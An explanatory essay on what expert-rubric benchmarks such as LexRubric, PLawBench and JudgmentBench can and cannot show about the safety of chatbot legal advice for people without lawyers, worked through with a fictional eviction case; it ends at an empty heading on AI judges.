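# What Benchmark Scores Show About the Safety of AI Legal Advice for the Public

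## Legal help from chatbots and what a test score is asked to prove

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini answer legal questions for anyone who types one, at any hour and often for nothing. People without a lawyer use them to find out what the law is and what they should do about it. Imagine a tenant who comes home on a Friday evening and finds an eviction notice on her door. Her landlord wants $1,900 in unpaid rent and has given her five days. She thinks she paid part of it. The legal aid office opens again on Monday, so she types "I got an eviction notice today, what do I do" into her phone and gets back a page of tidy, confident prose. (The tenant and her dates are fictional; real deadlines differ from place to place.)

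It is hard to find out directly whether she can rely on that page, so researchers give chatbots test questions and mark the answers against criteria written by lawyers. Other people then read the scores as evidence that the advice is or isn't safe for the public. Either conclusion depends on several assumptions, most of which have little to do with how much law the chatbot gets right.

### Chatbots, benchmarks and rubrics

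A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM, or "model" for short), a program that its developers have trained on a vast quantity of text to produce text in reply. Some chatbots also search the web before they answer. None of this is specific to law, and the same model serves the tenant and someone who wants a recipe. There are specialised services too. *AI in Legal Services* (Keating and Gosling, 2026), a report for the body that oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, lists CaseCraft.AI, which helps people through small claims, Garfield AI, which generates cheap debt recovery letters, and LawConnect, which gives instant advice on matters such as immigration and employment. But the experts interviewed for the report said that people now tend to start with general chatbots.

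A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. For legal help the scoring usually rests on a rubric, a list of criteria from experts against which someone marks each answer. A lawyer who wrote a rubric for the tenant's question might include these:

- explains that a landlord's notice is different from a court order
- gives the correct deadline for responding in her state
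- explains how to file a response with the court
- mentions that proof of the partial payment could matter
- names a legal aid office that serves her county

An answer that meets four of the five criteria in its rubric earns 80%. The criterion score is the average of these percentages over all the test questions, and it is normally the headline number. The whole-answer pass rate is a stricter measure, the share of answers that meet every criterion in their rubric. The two can differ widely. If ten answers each meet four criteria out of five, the criterion score is 80% and the whole-answer pass rate is zero.

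The testing company Vals AI and the funder NextLadder Ventures ran a benchmark of 23 AI systems on 252 scenarios about civil legal problems in six US states, EconoTimes reported in *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). The model GPT-5 played the person seeking help (a simulated user), and no member of the public took part. Another program (an AI judge) marked each conversation against the experts' rubrics. The best system met about 76% of the criteria.

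### Information and advice

The tenant's one-line question calls for both legal information and legal advice, which are easy to confuse. Legal information is a general statement of the law, such as whether a landlord needs a court order to remove a tenant or how long a tenant has to respond once a case begins. It is the same for every tenant in the state. Legal advice is guidance on what the law means for one person's facts and what that person should do. Advice for this tenant might be to file a response by Wednesday, state in it that she paid $700 on the third, and take her bank record of the payment to the hearing.

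People ask chatbots both for information about the law and for advice on what to do. In *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), a press release from the British legal charity JUSTICE, one person with a broken-down electric car typed "What are my rights?" and another, whose landlord was claiming a whole deposit, typed "What do i do?" *LLMs & Legal Aid* (Kuk and Harasta, 2025) analyses 3,847 usable queries that the Czech group Frank Bold collected in 2023 by letting the public put legal questions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. About 65% sought information and 35% sought advice, but the split is rough because a model sorted the queries and nobody checked the results.

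The line between legal information and legal advice blurs in practice. A tenant asks about eviction so that she can apply the answer to her own notice, and once she does, a general statement becomes advice. The distinction also affects who may lawfully give the help and who is liable for it.

### How many people ask

Survey results from 2026 on the use of chatbots for legal questions vary widely, partly because the survey questions differed and partly, perhaps, because of who ran the surveys. The Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports an online poll released with the polling company Morning Consult. In late May, 21% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for a legal question in the past seven days. The network is a policy forum, and the sponsors of its gala, held around the time the poll came out, included Anthropic, Amazon,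 Microsoft and Nvidia.

That 21% looks high beside other figures. A March survey for the research group Epoch AI found that about half of US adults had used an AI service in the past week (Ipsos, 2026). If both polls are right, roughly two in five of those users asked a legal question that week. But a third of the users in the Ipsos survey had used AI on only one day that week, and 62% had done no more than one or two quick tasks on their busiest day.

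Surveys also disagree about how many people have ever asked a chatbot for legal help. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026), an opinion piece by a Kansas defence lawyer, cites a survey by Clio, which sells software to law firms. In that survey, nearly one in four US adults had used AI to answer a legal question, and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer. *Survey* (Hollenbeck, 2026), written for the transcription company Rev, put the share who have turned to a chatbot for legal help at 65%. These numbers can hardly all be right. If a fifth of adults ask in any one week, far more than a quarter should have asked at some time, unless the same people ask every week.

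The share of people with a legal problem who used a chatbot for help is a more useful figure here. For JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, the charity and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. The researchers recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform, so the sample probably leans towards people comfortable with software, and the true share may be lower.

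Seventy-seven of the 233 also shared their chatbot conversations. Common topics included consumer disputes, housing (including evictions) and employment. People wanted the chatbot to draft letters, explain jargon and check their solicitor's work, and many wanted reassurance. Only 6% of the chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone. On average, the chatbot users drew on 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else with a dispute, but they were less likely to have gone to a solicitor (34% against 45%). JUSTICE has not yet studied how good the replies were or whether people acted on them.

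Rose (2026), in *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor*, reports that 39% of the 2,000 people surveyed by the British comparison website Uswitch would consider asking AI instead of a solicitor. The main reasons people gave for using AI in place of a professional were speed (43%), availability at any hour (42%) and cost (41%), and 29% thought the advice would be easy to verify. However, in YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of US adult citizens, 45% said that publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to give personalised legal advice, and 27% said they should.

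### What people have without a chatbot

For many people with a legal problem, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no professional help. *The 2022 Justice Gap Study* reports the figure that writers on this subject cite most: low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that had a substantial impact on them. The study was published by the Legal Services Corporation, the nonprofit that Congress set up in 1974 to fund civil legal aid. It defines "low-income" as a household income below 125% of the poverty threshold, which included about 50 million people.

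People had sought legal help for only 25% of these problems, so most of the 92% consists of problems that never reached a lawyer rather than requests that were refused. Among those who did not seek help for at least one problem, 46% gave worries about cost as a reason. In a separate count, organisations with funding from the Legal Services Corporation turned away 49% of the eligible requests they received, for lack of resources. The survey figure comparable to the 92% was 86% in 2017, but the Legal Services Corporation noted in *Low-Income Americans Face Immense Justice Gap* that the method had changed slightly, so some of the rise may come from the measurement. The more recent data are from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

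People in the tenant's position are among the worst served. Low-income people with high housing costs got no legal help, or not enough, for 95% of their civil legal problems, according to the Legal Services Corporation. It describes a New York tenant, Thania, who faced eviction over a debt caused by her landlord's overcharging and got help from legal aid. Middle-class people, who make up 52% of US adults, almost certainly would not get a free lawyer when they go to court, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the Struggle to Afford Lawyers Affects Middle-Income Americans* (2026). In England and Wales, about 32% of adults with a legal problem receive no professional support, according to the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*.

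### From a score to a verdict

With needs of that size, a good test score is tempting evidence. Vals AI set 80% of rubric criteria as the mark of a dependable first contact, and all 23 systems fell short of it. Suppose that next year's model reaches 85%. Could the tenant then depend on it? To say yes is to call the system fit for public use, meaning that people without a lawyer can rely on it for a stated purpose with an acceptable risk of harm. The argument from the score to that conclusion needs six premises:

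1. The rubric captures good advice.
2. Graders apply the rubric consistently.
3. The average score tells a person how far to trust one answer.
4. The test questions resemble what people ask.
5. People understand the answer and act on it well.
6. The error that remains is acceptable given the alternatives, and someone answers for it.

The argument depends on all six premises. Graders can agree perfectly while using a rubric that leaves out what matters, and a reader can misunderstand a flawless answer. A person who was 90% sure of each premise, with independent doubts, would be only about 53% sure of all six (0.9^6). If a premise is false, the score is no longer a sufficient reason to trust the chatbot, though its advice may still be good. A low score does not prove that the advice is bad either, since an answer can lose marks for omitting something that the tenant did not need.

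Suppose the lawyers who wrote the rubric gave marks for explaining the eviction process, listing common defences and recommending a lawyer, but forgot the deadline. The chatbot could then earn full marks with an answer that never mentions the Wednesday deadline, and the tenant who read it would miss the date.

Now suppose the rubric includes the deadline and the chatbot writes "respond promptly". One grader counts that as mentioning the deadline and another does not, so the same answer gets different scores. If the tenant picked this chatbot because it ranked above a rival, it may have ranked higher only because its grader was lenient.

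An average can mislead the tenant even when every answer has been marked correctly. A score of 85% might come from answers that each lack something small, or from mostly excellent answers and a few disastrous ones, and she can't tell which from the score. She also needs both an explanation of the law and a local service she can reach, and an average can hide a large difference in how well models provide the two. In the Vals AI test, EconoTimes reported, models met 78% to 87% of the criteria when explaining legal concepts, but 30% to 50% when identifying a specific service such as a local legal aid group.

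Test questions may differ greatly from the tenant's. A benchmark scenario might supply the state, the date of the notice and the payment history, whereas she typed one line and left out the partial payment because she had no idea that it mattered. In a similar commercial example from Davies, a business owner asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a contract but does not mention the email in which she agreed to wait another week. A chatbot that scores 85% when given full facts might do much worse on the tenant's single line, unless it asks her for the rest. Leaving out her state could be just as harmful, because the answer might then rest on a rule from somewhere else. Davies describes a chatbot offering a Tennessee ruling to someone who faces a charge in Kansas.

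People can misunderstand correct advice or fail to act on it. "File an answer with the court by Wednesday" is sound guidance if that is the deadline, but "answer" is a legal term for the formal document in which a defendant responds to a lawsuit. The tenant could reasonably take it to mean a reply and text her landlord. She could also read that only a court can order her out, feel relieved, and do nothing. The score would not reflect either mistake, because a test like Vals AI's marks responses before anyone acts on them.

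Finally, suppose that everything so far holds and the chatbot still gives the wrong date to one tenant in fifty. Whether that is tolerable depends partly on what the fifty tenants would have done without the chatbot, and many would have guessed. It also depends on what happens to the tenant who loses her home because of the error. A client of a regulated solicitor or law firm in England and Wales has professional oversight and an established complaints process, but the Legal Services Board points out that someone who uses an AI legal tool directly may have neither.

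## How expert rubrics turn an answer into a score

In *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*, the law firm Linklaters tested chatbots on 50 hard questions meant for a specialist two years into practice. Senior lawyers marked each answer out of ten, with five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity. The best chatbot in the first round, in October 2023, was Google's Bard, which scored 4.4. OpenAI's o1 scored 6.4 in the second round, but Linklaters still advised against using it for English legal advice without expert supervision.

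The Australian firm Allens used the same split in its 2025 benchmark and spelled out what each mark meant. An answer that was generally accurate and covered most issues got four out of five for substance. A single invented citation cut the citation mark to zero, but a correct, readable answer that rested on a made-up case could still get 7 out of 10. The average mark for substance rose from 1.92 out of five in 2024 to 4.3 in 2025, while even the best model averaged about 1.6 out of three for citations.

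The criterion "covers most issues" doesn't specify which issues, so an answer that misses only the tenant's filing deadline still gets four out of five for substance. Newer benchmarks list the issues for each question in advance. The first premise of the argument, that the rubric captures good advice, then depends on how well the experts draw up that list.

### Writing the criteria

*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how experts wrote its scoring criteria. The benchmark has 649 questions on Chinese law and 12,337 criteria, about 19 per question. Most of the questions (473) come from real requests for legal help, and experts wrote the rest in the style of a legal exam. For each question, the experts first wrote a reference answer, then broke a good answer down into criteria. Every question went through three rounds, each with a different expert, and the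 whole process cost about $154,000.

Each criterion had to test one thing, have a yes-or-no result, and be checkable from the answer alone. A criterion such as "Explains the deadline and how to file" tests two things, so a marker would not know how to score an answer that names the right form but gives no date. "Explains the deadline clearly" has no yes-or-no result. "Gives the correct deadline" requires the marker to look up the deadline. *PRBench* (2025), a collection of expert rubrics for law and finance, requires each criterion to contain all the information a marker needs, so the tenant's rubric would have to include "states that she must file a response by Wednesday". *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives an example of a rubric that lacks such information, awarding ten points for correct totals on 30 invoices without listing the totals.

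LexRubric's experts then gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10 points according to its importance. A negative criterion describes something the answer should not contain, such as advice to admit to a loan that the other side cannot prove. *PRBench* reserves 8 to 10 points for criteria that an answer must meet to address the question. It also has negative criteria, and an answer can lose points for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

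A list of required points works badly for legal problems that have more than one good answer. Suppose the tenant could either pay what she owes within the five days or contest the amount in court, and the rubric has four points for advice on paying and six for advice on contesting. An answer that recommends paying and explains it perfectly gets 40%. If the marker drops the six points for contesting from the total, the same answer gets 100%, even though it may be much less substantial. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading open-text legal answers, works through this arithmetic and concludes that marking the unused route "not applicable" does not settle what the total should be. It recommends giving credit for the reasoning, because giving credit only for the result penalises defensible alternatives and rewards guessing.

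*SoK* also recommends that experts finalize the rubric before anyone marks an answer. If a marker notices halfway through that the rubric omits the deadline, the experts should issue a new version and someone should re-mark every earlier answer with it, so that all the models are scored on the same criteria.

Chen and colleagues added a check that helps rank models but may be less useful for judging safety. They ran three models of different sizes from the same family on each question and flagged the question if the scores did not separate the models or if the small model came out ahead. Experts then repaired the rubric, or the team dropped the question. The benchmark shrank from 872 questions to 649 during this process. This check can lead to the removal of a question that large and small models get equally wrong, even though that question might matter to someone facing eviction.

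### The arithmetic

LexRubric's formula is typical of rubrics with penalties:

R = Σ pⱼmⱼ ÷ Σ max(pⱼ, 0)

Here pⱼ is the number of points for criterion j, and mⱼ is 1 if the answer fits the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The numerator adds up the points earned and subtracts the penalties. The denominator is the sum of all the positive points, which is the most an answer could earn. If every criterion is worth the same positive number of points, R is the share of criteria met. With enough penalties, R can fall below zero, and one small model averaged −0.02% on the hardest requests for legal help in LexRubric.

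Under this formula an answer can make up for any failure by doing well elsewhere. A gate prevents that. The experts declare some criteria mandatory, and the rule becomes:

gated score = R if the answer meets every mandatory criterion, and 0 if it misses any

A milder version caps the score at a failing mark instead of setting it to zero. Making every criterion mandatory produces the whole-answer pass rate, which a later section covers.

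### Two answers to the tenant

Suppose that a test question includes a tenant's state, the date of her notice and the $700 she has already paid. A housing lawyer writes ten criteria for the answer and weights each by the harm that omitting it could do. An answer that leaves out only the deadline can then score lower than one that leaves out three minor points.

| Criterion | Points by harm | Answer A | Answer B |
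|---|---|---|---|
| States that she must file a response by Wednesday | 10 | met | missed |
| Explains how and where to file it | 6 | met | met |
| Warns that the court can rule against her if she does not respond | 4 | met | met |
| Explains that a landlord's notice is different from a court order | 4 | met | met |
| Tells her to state in the response that she paid $700 | 4 | met | met |
| Tells her to bring the bank record to the hearing | 4 | met | met |
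| Names a legal aid office that serves her county | 4 | met | met |
| Mentions that the landlord might accept a payment plan | 2 | missed | met |
| Suggests keeping a copy of everything she files | 1 | missed | met |
| Cites the statute on eviction notices | 1 | missed | met |

A meets seven of the ten criteria and B meets nine, so B scores higher when the criteria are weighted equally. When they are weighted by harm, A scores higher, with 36 of the 40 points to B's 30.

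| Marking rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 70% | 90% |
| Weights by harm | 90% | 75% |
| Weights by harm, deadline mandatory | 90% | 0% |

The reversal happens whenever the deadline is worth more than A's three omissions combined, which here total four points. B's 75% still looks respectable, close to the 76% that the best system reached in the Vals AI test, even though a tenant who relied on B could miss her deadline and lose by default. Only the gate gives B a score low enough to warn people against relying on it.

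If B instead gave the wrong date, a week on Friday, it would still score 75% without a negative criterion, because a wrong date and a missing date fail the same test. The wrong date is worse for the tenant, because she might look for a missing date but has no reason to look for one she thinks she already has. If the lawyer adds a criterion that deducts 10 points for stating a deadline later than the real one, B's score drops to 20 out of 40, or 50%.

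The harm weights are the lawyer's opinion, and another lawyer might choose different ones. Some evidence supports giving the deadline the highest weight. Hagan's *Measuring What Matters* reports research at Stanford's Legal Design Lab in which 46 members of the public tried AI tools for legal help and 21 legal professionals ranked the qualities of a good answer. The most harmful errors concerned procedure, such as wrong filing deadlines, court names and steps.

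Gates magnify the rubric's mistakes, so a lawyer should make a criterion mandatory only when sure of it. If the court is closed on Wednesday and the true deadline is Thursday, the lawyer's gate gives zero to every answer with the correct deadline. An answer that tells the tenant where to find the deadline on her court papers might also get zero, even though it would serve her well.

### How legal benchmarks allocate the marks

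Real benchmarks differ a good deal in what earns points, and the differences affect which model comes out on top.

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from Chinese cases, with 850 questions and about 12,500 rubric items. Sixty of the questions imitate a member of the public consulting a lawyer. Experts adapted them from court judgments and deliberately left out or blurred important facts. The model earns points for the questions it asks in return. It gets three points for asking about a fact that decides the case, such as whether a particular person signed the IOU, two for a fact that substantially affects liability or compensation, and one for a matter of detail. An answer loses one or two points for overly assertive wording that might mislead the client, three to six for a moderately harmful suggestion, and all its points for helping the client evade the law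 or fake evidence.

PLawBench combines penalties with a gate, and a score can depend heavily on which of them a marker applies. Suppose an answer earns 20 of 22 points for its questions but also contains a bad suggestion. The answer gets 77% if the marker calls the suggestion moderately harmful and deducts three points, but zero if the marker calls it severely harmful.

Of the 24 models that Shi and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 scored highest both overall (69.67%) and on public consultation (79.57%). But the overall score is a poor guide to consultation, because consultation makes up only a fifth of it and the rest comes from case analysis and drafting. Baidu's Ernie 5.0 scored 63% on case analysis and 28% on consultation, which suggests that a model can reason tolerably about a complete set of facts and still be bad at finding out what those facts are.

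LexRubric groups its criteria into six dimensions: legal accuracy, reasoning and logic, completeness, clarity and structure, task compliance, and ethics and safety. Of 18 models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall score, 75.21%, almost level with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. Most of the strong models did better on exam questions than on real requests for help. Kimi K2.6 scored 82% on the exams and 73% on the requests.

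The dimension most relevant to the tenant may be ethics and safety, which covers unsafe, misleading, unlawful and overconfident advice. It accounts for only 500 of the 12,337 criteria, or 4%. Kimi K2.6 scored 43% on it, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73% but came sixth overall. Someone who compared the two by headline score would choose Kimi without learning that it did much worse on safety. Chen and colleagues caution that even a model with a high score still needs a person to supervise it when a legal decision has serious consequences.

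Which model ranks best on Chinese legal questions evidently depends on the benchmark. LexRubric and PLawBench both test Chinese law with rubrics written by legal experts, but GPT-5.2 came first of 24 models on PLawBench and fourteenth of 18 on LexRubric, where it scored 56%. Two other models tested on both, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2, ranked below GPT-5.2 on PLawBench and above it on LexRubric. The benchmarks also use different questions and AI judges, so the rubrics may not fully explain the different rankings.

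In *Pub-LawBench*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to measure what ordinary people need from an answer. They argue that existing benchmarks favour what satisfies professionals, and they add three measures for the public. Content relevance is the share of key points in a reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. Legal normativity combines scores for accurate citations, logical consistency and professional terminology, weighted 2:2:1. Format usability is the sum of scores for the document's structure and its similarity to the reference text.

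The aim is good, but the measures don't suit it well. Answers earn points for professional terminology, although a tenant would usually be better off with plain words. The "usability" score compares documents with a template and a reference, but doesn't measure whether a person managed to use them. Zheng and colleagues report these measures on four tasks: summarising facts, writing legal reasoning, drafting a defence and drafting a judgment. A tenant may well need a defence but would never have to draft a judgment.

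Among the 17 models, Google's Gemini 3 had the highest average for content relevance, at 85.3%, and the commercial models scored above 0.97 out of 1 for normativity. Most models also produced well-organized structures but were worse at filling in the content. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had mastered document frameworks but lacked actionable detail. This suggests that a model can score well on legal form and still leave the reader unsure what to do next.

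The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* has the list closest to the tenant's needs, with about two dozen criteria in six categories. It doesn't include scores for particular models. The lab developed the list through interviews and rating sessions with members of the public and legal help experts. Under its criteria, a good answer uses plain language, is specific to the person's jurisdiction, lays out steps the person can take, gives contact details for services, and asks for missing information such as the person's location. It must not misrepresent the law, the forms or the procedure, which explicitly includes deadlines.

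Hagan, drawing on the same research programme, reports that both the public and the experts ranked citations low, whereas the law firms Linklaters and Allens gave them 30% of the marks. Both choices make sense for their readers, since a lawyer needs to check the cited authority and most tenants will never open it, though a tenant might show it to her landlord. A high mark on a law firm's test is therefore weak evidence that an answer is good for the public, and the same may be true of public-focused tests and answers for lawyers.

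### What the criteria miss

A rubric catches the errors its writers expected but can miss others. Suppose Answer A also says that the tenant can stop paying rent once she has filed her response, which is false in her state. Because no criterion covers this error, Answer A still scores 90%, even though following its advice would put the tenant further behind on rent.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this weakness in medicine. They took a model's answers to questions from three medical benchmarks, had another model add one error to each without changing anything else, and marked both versions against the same rubric. The score often did not change. In one case, the error multiplied a dose by a hundred. Clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

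Rubrics were most likely to miss an error when their writers could not have anticipated the relevant fact. They distinguished correct answers from false ones mostly through criteria that named specific facts. When Farrow and colleagues removed those criteria in a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and false answers, the share of ties between a correct answer and a hard-to-spot false one rose from 3.6% to 39%. This mechanism is not specific to medicine. In a legal rubric, the criterion "States that she must file by Wednesday" will catch a wrong filing date but miss a wrong statement about rent.

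An answer can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true. It could spend four reassuring paragraphs explaining that only a court can order the tenant out, mention Wednesday in the last line, and still meet both criteria. Hagan gives the example of a tenant whose landlord refuses to make repairs. In many US states she may lawfully withhold rent, but tenants who do so often face eviction proceedings and lose because they did not follow the strict procedure. A rubric that gives a point for mentioning the right would give it even to an answer that leaves out the risk. Too much caution also does harm, because repeated advice to see a lawyer can discourage people who don't have one from doing anything.

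An answer can also earn points for advice that the reader cannot carry out. B names the right legal aid office and earns its four points, but it is Friday evening and the office is closed until Monday. A tenant told to "file in person at the courthouse" may not have a free morning or a printer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that legal information may be correct and still unusable, and the Stanford criterion of clear steps partly addresses this problem. But a marker can confirm that the steps are present without checking whether this tenant can take them by Wednesday.

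Hagan argues that a slightly less precise answer with clear steps can be worth more than an accurate one without them. The example of a good answer tells the person to file a response within a short time, "often 7 days", and adds that the period may differ. This advice could be ruinous for a tenant who has only five days and misses the caveat. The answer would probably earn the point for clear steps, but reasonable markers could disagree about whether it also earns the point for not misrepresenting a deadline.

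Rubric designers can add negative criteria for foreseeable errors. Farrow and colleagues found that criteria aimed at a known type of error caught more of those errors, but someone had to specify the type in advance. Checking the answer's claims against retrieved sources caught some errors that the rubric had missed. Both methods also flagged problems in the original answers, so a designer who relies on them will probably penalise some good advice.

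A broader remedy is to mark everything the answer states, as well as everything it should have stated. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) does this with two scores. Recall is how many of the required points the answer covers, and precision is how much of its content is accurate and relevant. Pub-LawBench's content relevance score measures only recall, as does any checklist without penalties. The false sentence about rent would lower A's precision but not its recall. *VLAIR*, Vals AI's 2025 test of AI products on 200 US legal research questions, similarly gives half of the weighted score to accuracy, which it defines as being substantively correct "with no incorrect elements".

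A lawyer could also read the whole answer and judge whether it would help, and would probably notice the buried deadline and the closed office. Guha (2026) argues in *LegalBench2* for measuring this kind of judgement, because much legal work is better or worse rather than right or wrong, and experts may reasonably disagree about which work is better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares rubric scores with lawyers' choices between two outputs on 30 real-world legal tasks. Overall judgements and catch-all criteria depend much more on the marker than a specific criterion such as "states that she must file by Wednesday" does. A marker who does not know that the sentence about rent is false will pass it under any scheme. The next section covers how far markers agree in practice.

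## How far lawyers and AI judges agree on a good answer

Suppose two housing lawyers each mark 100 chatbot answers against the criterion "explains how to file a response", and they give the same mark to 90 of them. This agreement is weaker than it seems if each lawyer passes 90 of the 100 answers, because they would then agree on most answers even if they handed out their passes at random.

### Agreement beyond chance

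Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two markers, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the markers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them gives a pass. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two criteria with the same raw agreement can have very different kappas:

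| | Criterion most answers meet | Criterion half the answers meet |
|---|---|---|
| Both lawyers pass the answer | 85 | 45 |
| Only the first passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Both fail it | 5 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the first column, 15 answers received a fail from at least one of the two lawyers, but only five received a fail from both. These answers could leave a tenant without filing instructions, so the raw figure of 90% overstates how well the lawyers agree on the answers that matter most.

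Kappa can also make agreement look too low. *From Judgments to Issues*, a 2026 study of legal extraction, warns that kappa becomes unstable when most items receive the same rating. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people checked AI reasoning about human rights cases and disagreed in only 11 of 240 cases about whether a step was present, yet the chance-corrected figures were between 0.09 and 0.14. It is best to read the raw and chance-corrected figures together and ignore labels such as "substantial", which *AppellateGen* (2026) applies to a kappa of 0.452 that many researchers would call moderate.

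### How often lawyers disagree

Lawyers agree fairly well on narrow criteria. In *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three attorneys marked 341 criteria for answers to questions about US law. Pairs of attorneys agreed 83.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.644. The choice of questions favoured agreement, because the benchmark includes only those with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on.

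Whole essays are harder to mark consistently. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers graded each of 45 solutions to German law problems without knowing who or what had written them. The highest and lowest marks for the same solution differed by an average of 23.9 points on a 100-point scale where 50 is a pass. *BenGER* also cites a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

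Some of this disagreement comes from gaps in the marking rules. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three Thai bar examiners mark the same 15 exam answers, each out of ten. In three of the answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion but left out a decisive section of the law, and the official rules did not specify how to mark that. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The examiners' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.36 for all 15 answers and 0.73 without those three.

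A vague deadline could split lawyers in the same way. If an answer tells the tenant to file "by the middle of next week", one lawyer might pass it and another might fail it because the tenant could wait until Thursday and miss the deadline. A third lawyer would break the tie but would not make the phrase any safer.

### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

Lawyers may find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to score each one against a rubric. JudgmentBench, released by Yang and colleagues in May 2026, compared the two methods. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 choices between pairs. The 30 tasks came from the legal AI company Harvey and resemble work at large US firms, such as drafting a checklist for a share purchase.

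To compare the methods fairly, the researchers needed a quality ranking that depended on neither. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to each task at three levels (excellent, good and intermediate). The instructions differed only in the level set for six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance), which was the same for all six. The model wrote 50 versions at each level. For a given task, a lawyer either scored one response from each level against the rubric or chose the better response in each of the three pairs.

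| Measure | Choosing between pairs | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single comparisons that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the lawyers' order matched the intended one exactly, and 0 means the two were unrelated. The first row combines all the lawyers' judgements on a task, and the second takes comparisons one at a time. A single lawyer's choice matched the intended order only two times in three, compared with half the time for guessing. Combining many choices cancels out much of the individual error, so the combined order can be nearly perfect, but someone who shows two chatbot answers to one lawyer doesn't get that benefit.

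Combining scores helps less if the criteria don't capture what makes one response better than another. Yang and colleagues compared responses from different levels on each criterion, and about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Removing the rubrics' penalties made little difference to the lawyers' results.

The study's main weakness is that "excellent" describes what the researchers asked the model to write, which may differ from what it wrote. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the method and found the differences realistic, but GPT-5.4 chose the excellent response over the good one in only 69 of 100 pairs. The six qualities also varied together, whereas a real answer might be thorough but imprecise.

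Length is a more serious problem. In 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, the response intended to be better was also longer. Yang and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite the weaker response to be longer than the excellent one, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 such pairs. The share of choices favouring the excellent response fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

They estimated the role of length with a simple model. Let L be the number of percentage points that go with being longer, and Q the advantage that remains:

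50 + Q + L = 70.3
50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the original advantage over guessing is associated with length. The model assumes that being longer helps a response as much as being shorter hurts it. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, because a longer response can contain more useful analysis. But the experiment provides much weaker evidence that lawyers' choices reliably track legal quality than that lawyers choose quickly and that these rubrics missed the intended differences.

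### A preference has no pass mark

Suppose a lawyer compares two answers to the tenant. One tells her to respond within two weeks, and the other within ten days. The second is better, but she would miss her Wednesday deadline if she relied on either.

More comparisons would not solve this problem. Yang and colleagues combined the lawyers' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a strength θ and estimates the probability that a lawyer prefers A to B:

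P(A over B) = e^θ(A) ÷ (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B))

Adding the same number to every strength leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the choices show how far apart the answers are but not how strong an answer must be to be safe to follow. Three dangerous answers could produce the same figures as three good ones. Researchers could include an answer that lawyers had separately judged to be just safe enough, but any conclusion about safety would then depend on that judgement.

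Preferences can still capture qualities that a checklist misses. LegalBench2, the benchmark that Guha describes, uses rankings from several attorneys in fields that include civil legal aid. The project's website, LegalBench V2, gives the example of two summaries of a court ruling. One states the holding accurately but only after two paragraphs of procedural history, while the other opens with it. A checklist could give both the same mark, but a litigator would probably prefer the second. A checklist could also fail to mark down an answer for burying the tenant's deadline.

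Guha also proposes separate leaderboards for individual attorneys, which would preserve disagreements that an average hides. Two lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the tenant should pay or contest the debt, but if they disagree about the last day to file, at least one of them is wrong. Their preferences alone don't show whether they differ in judgement or one has made a mistake about the law, so a benchmark for the public would need to check the facts separately.

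### How an AI judge marks an answer

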